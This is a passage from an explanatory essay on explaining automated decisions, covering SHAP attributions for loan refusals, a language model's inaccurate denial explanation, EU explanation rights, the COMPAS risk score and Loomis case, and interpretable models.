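The result for income needs a similar correction. Income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which Pratama and Tseng treat as a sign that the direction of its effect is unreliable. But SHAP compares each person with a background sample. Even in a model where a higher income always reduces risk, SHAP would show income raising the predicted risk for people who earn less than usual and lowering it for people who earn more. We would therefore expect an even split from a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model.

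Pratama and Tseng's most useful finding for a lender is that the model relied heavily on a feature that summarises others, a loan grade from A to G. They describe the grade as depending partly on the applicant's past defaults, yet a recorded default ranked sixteenth of the 17 features. A notice based on these credits would name the grade and omit the default that helped to produce it. The notice would be accurate about the model, but the applicant couldn't check or correct a letter grade that somebody else had assigned.

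The CFPB's treatment of credit reports suggests that naming only the grade would be risky. A lender that refuses someone because of overdue debts in a credit report has to name the overdue debts, not just say that it used a report. An internal grade isn't quite the same, since the model scores it directly. Still, a lender that calculates its own grade should also explain the grade's inputs, so that the applicant learns which facts mattered.

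A simpler model would avoid some of these difficulties, because each factor's contribution is easy to calculate in a model without interactions. But on this data set, at the chosen cut-offs, a logistic regression would have refused 570 of the 5,095 test applicants who repaid their loans, compared with 40 for the combined model, and it missed more defaults. Pratama and Tseng didn't test a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, which might have been simple and more accurate than the logistic regression.

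### A written explanation that reversed the reasons

Pratama and Tseng followed the usual advice for keeping a language model close to the evidence. They gave it the four most important features and the direction of each one's effect, told it to mention at least three, and chose its most likely word at each step instead of sampling. They then closely examined the explanation for one applicant, who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% chance of default.

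The text attributed the denial to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and plan to start a venture. It was right only about home ownership. According to the credits, the other three had slightly lowered the risk. Age was not among the four features supplied, and the text omitted the size of the loan, whose credit of 0.33 was by far the largest. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common assumptions about risky borrowers.

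One case can't show how often this happens, as they acknowledge. It does show that careful instructions and a fixed output don't guarantee an accurate explanation. They propose three automatic checks:

- every factor named in the text was in the list supplied;
- the text gives each factor the same direction as its credit;
- the text mentions the most important factor.

This explanation would have failed all three checks, and the lender could have sent a standard template instead. The checks are useful, but they compare the text only with the feature credits, so a text that accurately repeats wrong credits will pass.

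These particular SHAP attributions may be unreliable. The model receives the loan amount, the applicant's income, and the loan as a share of income, which is determined by the other two. SHAP varies the three separately, so many of the altered applications are impossible. The slight attribution in favour of income therefore doesn't show what would happen if this person earned more, because the loan's share of income would also fall. A lender should treat the three as one group, as Nair and colleagues do with related measures, and recalculate the share whenever it changes the income or the loan.

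### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

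The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

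The explanation an EU applicant can reasonably expect is closer to a counterfactual than to a list of principal reasons. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a US lender could name overdue accounts and inquiries in its notice without saying how much either mattered. An EU applicant could reasonably expect to learn that using less of their available credit would have lowered their predicted risk considerably. But the EU applicant usually has to ask for this information, while a US lender must write to everyone it refuses.

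Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the data protection rule, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

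Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. But Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, so the postponement may not cover it. The data protection right applies in either case.

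### What to test for each refused applicant

A lender can estimate how often its notices are wrong by measuring its explainer's errors, including the worst ones, on a sample. It can also check each notice before sending it. Baseline Shapley already requires the model's prediction for every combination of the applicant's and the reference's values, so the lender has most of the predictions it needs for this check.

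1. Confirm which stage refused the application. If an automatic rule or a member of staff made the decision, an explanation of the model gives the wrong reasons.
2. Replace each named factor with its value for an applicant who was just approved. If the predicted risk doesn't fall, try the factor together with each of the others, since two problems can each be enough to cause the same penalty. A factor that makes no difference in any combination shouldn't be in the notice.
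3. Do the same for the factors that the notice leaves out. If correcting one of them alone would lead to approval, add it or record why it isn't a principal reason.
4. Repeat the calculation with several other applicants who were just approved. If the main reasons change, the notice depends on the choice of reference, and somebody should look at the case.
5. For a group such as card debt, change the balance, the limit and any other fields separately to find out which one to name. Recalculate any field that depends on them.
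6. Compare the final wording with the verified reasons, whether a person, a template or a language model wrote it.

Suppose the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example is 3.5 above the approval cut-off in log-odds. The two-reason notice passes the second check, because correcting overdue accounts or inquiries reduces the risk. It fails the third, because correcting either credit history or use of credit would be enough for approval and the notice mentions neither. Listing all four factors would fix this. For Nair's first applicant, who missed approval by 0.22, credit history and inquiries are the only groups that contribute enough to reverse the decision, and the notice already names both.

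The third check becomes less useful very close to the cut-off. If an applicant misses approval by 0.01, almost any small improvement would reverse the decision, and the lender could end up with a dozen reasons. The lender then needs a rule for choosing among them, written before it sees the cases. Choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions is a reasonable rule, provided that the reference is also close to the cut-off.

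Some cases will still need a member of staff, and the lender has to decide them within 30 days of the completed application, even when the decision is hard to explain.

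## Explaining risk scores in sentencing and bail

Many US courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) reports that about a third of US counties use one when deciding whom to hold before trial. Some judges also see one at sentencing. The best-known tool is COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant). Researchers who test explanation methods often use "COMPAS" to mean a public set of Florida court records rather than the tool itself, whose formula is secret.

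### How a COMPAS score reaches the judge

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, describes how a score from the COMPAS questionnaire was produced and used in sentencing. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. One part of the result covers needs, such as housing or drug treatment. The other is a chart with three bars, which rate the risks of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending from 1 to 10. In Loomis's case, the risk assessment was attached to the report that the judge read before sentencing.

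Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. All three scores in his risk report were high. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

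Loomis could check some of the inputs to his score because his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how much each answer had added to his score. If he had really been arrested eight times, he could have pointed out the mistake but not shown the judge whether it changed his score.

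The bars are also easy to misread. An 8 means that the person's raw score falls in the eighth decile of a comparison group, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The justices described that group as a national sample, while *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes it as a local population. The same raw score could be an 8 in one group and a 6 in another, so anyone explaining the bar has to name the group.

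### What the court allowed and required

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check its accuracy, because it described a group instead of him, and because it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the score. They may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor on supervision, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

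Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning about these limits. The warning has to state that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin;
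- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

This is useful information about the tool, but it is the same for every defendant and explains nobody's score.

The permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. The judge was allowed to consider it when deciding whether Loomis could live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison him. For a defendant who will go to prison unless he gets probation, these are nearly the same question. The trial judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody can test his claim by repeating the decision without the score, the way a tester can rerun a model without one of its inputs.

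Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

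### Explaining a score and justifying a sentence

Even a complete and faithful explanation of Loomis's score would not have justified his sentence. Judges sentence people to deter crime, rehabilitate, punish and protect the public, and the risk of reoffending matters for only some of these purposes. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. An explanation that listed youth and unemployment as reasons for that score would be accurate. But unemployment is a poor reason to punish someone more, and many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy.

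A good explanation could still help a judge avoid counting the same facts twice. The judge in Loomis's case said the score reinforced what the other factors suggested. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, so Loomis's record may have counted against him both directly and through the score.

Knowing the weights would also help a judge account for facts that the tool leaves out. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives the example of a defendant who has joined a new drug treatment programme. A judge who doesn't know how much age or past arrests added to the score can't weigh the programme against those factors on a common scale.

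### How a surrogate can name factors that a score ignores

Outsiders can't run LIME or SHAP on COMPAS, because both have to query the model on altered inputs. They can only collect existing scores and fit a surrogate model to them. The news organisation ProPublica did this in 2016 with records from Broward County, Florida. It concluded that being African American led to a higher score, even after accounting for criminal history and sex.

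A surrogate of this kind can give weight to a factor that the secret formula doesn't contain. Suppose a score is 2, plus 4 for anyone without a job. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are unemployed, so the average scores are 4 and 3. If the surrogate includes the group but not employment, it will give membership of group A a weight of 1. That weight correctly describes the difference in average scores, but it is wrong as an account of what the formula uses.

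A surrogate that has every input can still mislead if it assumes the wrong shape for an input's effect. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of the COMPAS study, estimates how age affects the raw score for violence. The age term is about −2.29 at 20, −3.77 at 40 and −4.38 at 60, so it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In a hypothetical case, the score depends only on this term, half of group A are 20 and half are 60, and everyone in group B is 40. A straight line through group A's scores gives −3.33 at 40. Group B's actual score is 0.43 lower, and a linear surrogate attributes that difference to group membership, even though two people of the same age would get the same score in either group.

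### The reconstruction of COMPAS and the replies

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that ProPublica made this second kind of mistake. Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of the person's age, their age at first arrest, and three subscales that cover past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. The researchers could compute only 11 of the 26 questionnaire items behind those subscales. For the general score, they had 4 of 26, because the records have no data on work, education or drug use.

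Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw COMPAS score at each age instead of fitting a surrogate to all the scores. If every subscale can only add to the score, the lowest score should belong to somebody with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers, leaving only the effect of age. Under the formula in the guide, these scores should form a straight line, but they formed a bent one. After subtracting the estimated age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that, once age and criminal history are taken into account, the score does not necessarily depend on race.

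This conclusion is rightly qualified with "not necessarily." The method assumes that at most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers couldn't check this assumption for work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the tool's designers could verify the result. Race could also be related to answers the researchers never saw, such as how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage.

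Northpointe replied that the guide describes the formula informally, for practitioners, and leaves out transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, and they took the reply as a sign that age enters the formula nonlinearly. That seems a fair reading, although the company didn't give the transformation. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, an error they could not have found without being told. When they switched to arrests, the lower edge of the scores became somewhat clearer.

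Even the number of inputs was disputed. Critics often wrote that COMPAS uses 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls this highly misleading because most of the 137 items measure needs and play no part in the risk score.

ProPublica's better-known finding, which doesn't depend on a surrogate, is that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high risk, and that white defendants were more often wrongly labelled low risk. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the analysis used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Unequal error rates therefore can't prove that a formula uses race, though the errors harm people whether or not it does.

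In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a processing error in the files that track reoffending over two years. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, warn against using such data as a routine benchmark without considering the complexities of criminal justice. Researchers have still tested many explainers on the COMPAS data.

### An experiment with explained risk scores

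Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai used the same records to test whether explanations improve people's predictions. They trained a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on six facts about each defendant: age, earlier convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, and the type and degree of the current charge. They recruited people online and kept the answers of 559 who passed attention checks. Each participant read 30 profiles, which also gave the defendant's race and gender, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the defendant was to commit another crime before trial.

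One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the model's score. The other four groups saw the score with an explanation. Two of these groups got SHAP results, with one seeing every feature that raised or lowered the score and the other seeing only the strongest feature in each direction. The remaining two groups each got three counterfactuals from DiCE, which were changed profiles that would have moved the defendant across the line between high and lower risk. These could change any of the six facts in the "diverse" version, but only age, earlier convictions and the degree of the charge in the "selective" version.

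The table shows one minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The last column shows what share of the gap between unaided participants and the model each group closed.

| What participants saw | Prediction score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| With full SHAP list | 0.76 | 54% |
| With strongest SHAP features | 0.75 | 47% |
| With diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
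| With selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

All five groups did better than people without the model, whose score works out at about 0.71. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the model's risk score alone. Most of these groups did about as well as someone who answered 5 out of 10 for every defendant, who would be off by 0.5 each time and score 0.75. The model scored only 0.80.

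Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether participants could judge the model. Only participants with diverse counterfactuals gave ratings of its accuracy that matched the accuracy they had experienced, and only those with the full SHAP list could tell how fair it had been, measured by the difference in false alarms between Black and white defendants. Both results are tentative because the researchers report 20 such tests, excluding one behaviour that every group showed, and chance alone would make about one of them significant.

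In every group, people followed the model more when it was more accurate for the cases they saw, which is a basic form of calibration. They did this even without explanations, so the behaviour can't be attributed to the explanations. No group followed the model less when it was less fair, and no group could judge its own performance.

Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 for those who saw only the score and 0.59 for those who also saw diverse counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased and had adjusted for it. But no explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in the participants' own false alarms.

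Diverse counterfactuals helped people when the model was wrong. But people given them did no better overall than with the model's score alone, so they probably did worse when the model was right. People who simply trusted the model less would show the same pattern. Several participants disliked the counterfactuals, either because the changed profiles had extreme ages or unrelated crimes, or because the counterfactuals showed how the model's decision could have been different but not why it made that decision.

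The participants were paid volunteers, not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed. Their question was also narrower than the model's task, covering crime before trial rather than reoffending in general. The result is still consistent with the study of fraud analysts by Amarasinghe and colleagues, in which a score helped professionals but explanations of it did not.

### Explanations between opposed parties

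In both experiments, whoever supplied the explanation wanted the reader to decide well. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this makes a fundamental difference. A developer debugging a model and a company working with doctors both want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues place bail and sentencing decisions in the same category as the loan refusal.

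They start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Different explainers often give different explanations, and the provider chooses which explainer to run, how to run it, and which model to use. In one of their tests, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet the SHAP explanations for those shared predictions could be quite different. On German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression.

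All of these explanations may be faithful to the models they describe, but the provider can pick a convenient one and the recipient has no grounds for demanding another. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations conceal its use of a protected attribute.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that we trust a human expert partly because we can test what they say over many years, so they would lose their reputation if they lied. A person who gets a single explanation from an algorithm has no such protection. This is true of most defendants but less so of their lawyers, because a public defender's office sees hundreds of scores from the same tool and could collect the explanations and look for contradictions.

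The argument is strongest against open-ended explanations such as "your criminal history was important" and weaker against claims that somebody can check. If the state tells a defendant that two fewer arrests would have lowered his score from 8 to 5, one run of the tool can show whether that is true. The state could still choose the least helpful of many true claims, so the defendant should be able to ask how changes he chooses would affect his score.

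### What an independent examiner needs to see

An examiner has to query the model even to check whether an explanation belongs to it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with that access should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, using data and measures the examiner chooses. This is good advice for finding discrimination across thousands of cases. But they go too far in calling the explanations useless once the examiner has access, because a defendant still needs an explanation of their own score, and the examiner can test whether it is true.

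Query access would have settled one of the disputes in *Loomis*. Loomis argued that COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS scores men and women in the same way and then compares each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its case, but an examiner with query access could enter the same answers twice and change only the sex. A change in the raw score would show that the formula uses sex, while a change in only the 1-to-10 score would show that the state was right.

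The examiner should also be able to recompute an individual's score from corrected answers. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low scores, but couldn't tell whether the scores were correct or came from typing or calculation errors. Northpointe has since said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, agency staff could check a disputed score now, without a court making the formula public.

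An examiner can't tell from queries alone whether the scores predict reoffending. Checking this requires the scores of local defendants and a record of who reoffended, broken down by group. The Wisconsin court had no study of this kind for its own state. These records will always be incomplete, because people in jail have no chance to reoffend outside it.

With the source code and training data, the examiner could retrain the model and see how much its results depend on the developer's choices, but this would not establish a single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would find it hard to argue that one reasonable network design was right and another wrong, even if the two led to different explanations.

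### Replacing the explainer with a readable model

Rudin and colleagues would avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read. Their example, a rule found by an algorithm, predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using the rule, but it shows how a readable model would help defendants. A 21-year-old with two prior offences can see that the prediction would change if one of them was a clerical error. Anyone can also see that the rule treats men and women differently, and object to it.

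The case for simple models depends on their being as accurate as complicated ones, and the evidence from recidivism data mostly supports this. The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is AUROC, where guessing gives 0.50. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites a summary of COMPAS studies with values from 0.50 to 0.73, and a California study found 0.70 for general reoffending but less for violence. The boosted model in the pretrial experiment reached 0.68. These figures come from different populations, so we can't use them to rank the models. A more direct comparison, which Justice Abrahamson cites, found that gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted recidivism as well as COMPAS did.

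The likely reason is that nobody can predict reoffending well from the available records, so a complicated model has few additional patterns to use. Simple models do worse on some other data. A logistic regression made far more mistakes than Pratama and Tseng's combined model on their loan application data, and a short rule about pixels isn't a realistic alternative for photographs.

Criminologists who replied to Rudin and colleagues raised other objections. Shawn Bushway worried that a score built on age and past crimes ignores things people can change, such as joining a re-entry programme. Rudin and colleagues agreed decisions shouldn't depend on age and history alone, but said reliable data on such programmes rarely exist. They would let judges adjust a published score instead. Greg Ridgeway argued that Rudin and colleagues had overlooked COMPAS's second purpose, identifying people's needs.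 They replied that the company should still show that so many personal questions are necessary, including some about the criminal histories of family members.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, accused its critics of confusing complexity with secrecy. This is a good objection, but it doesn't help the company much, because by its own account COMPAS is a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. A formula that simple could be published as a table of points, and courts would then need neither a post-hoc explanation nor a new model. Rudin and colleagues report that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

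A readable model can still be unfair, out of date or wrong for the local population. Bordt and colleagues worry about developers' freedom to choose among explanations, and some of that freedom remains with a readable model because several simple rules may predict equally well while using different factors. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests.

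Explainers are still useful to the people who build the models. A developer can train a complicated model alongside a simple one, use SHAP to see where they differ, and add any real pattern to the simple model. The developer can check each pattern found with SHAP by running both models.

### Interpretable language models

Some developers are now trying to build explanations into much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the company Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who proposed the weight-randomisation test for explainers.

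Just before the model chooses a word, its calculation passes through a layer of concepts, many with names people can understand. The team prepared a library of more than 33,000 such concepts and used it to label over a trillion words and word fragments of training text. Each possible word's score is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so nobody has to estimate those contributions afterwards. A developer can also turn a concept up or down and see how the output changes.

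The design also addresses a problem that affects LIME and SHAP, which is how to represent a missing feature in the model's input. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so an explainer can hide a word without giving the model an input unlike anything in its training.

According to Madsen and colleagues, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Their scaling experiments are more informative because they compare models trained with and without the layer at many sizes. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. The models' concepts also matched human labels more closely as the models got larger.

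These are the developer's own results. Even if the sum is exact, a concept's name may not accurately describe what the concept responds to. Some of each prediction also passes through parts of the layer that have no human label, and the network that activates the concepts is still a large transformer that nobody can read directly. Predicting reoffending from a few dozen answers is a much easier problem, since a court can ask for a formula short enough to print in the presentence report.
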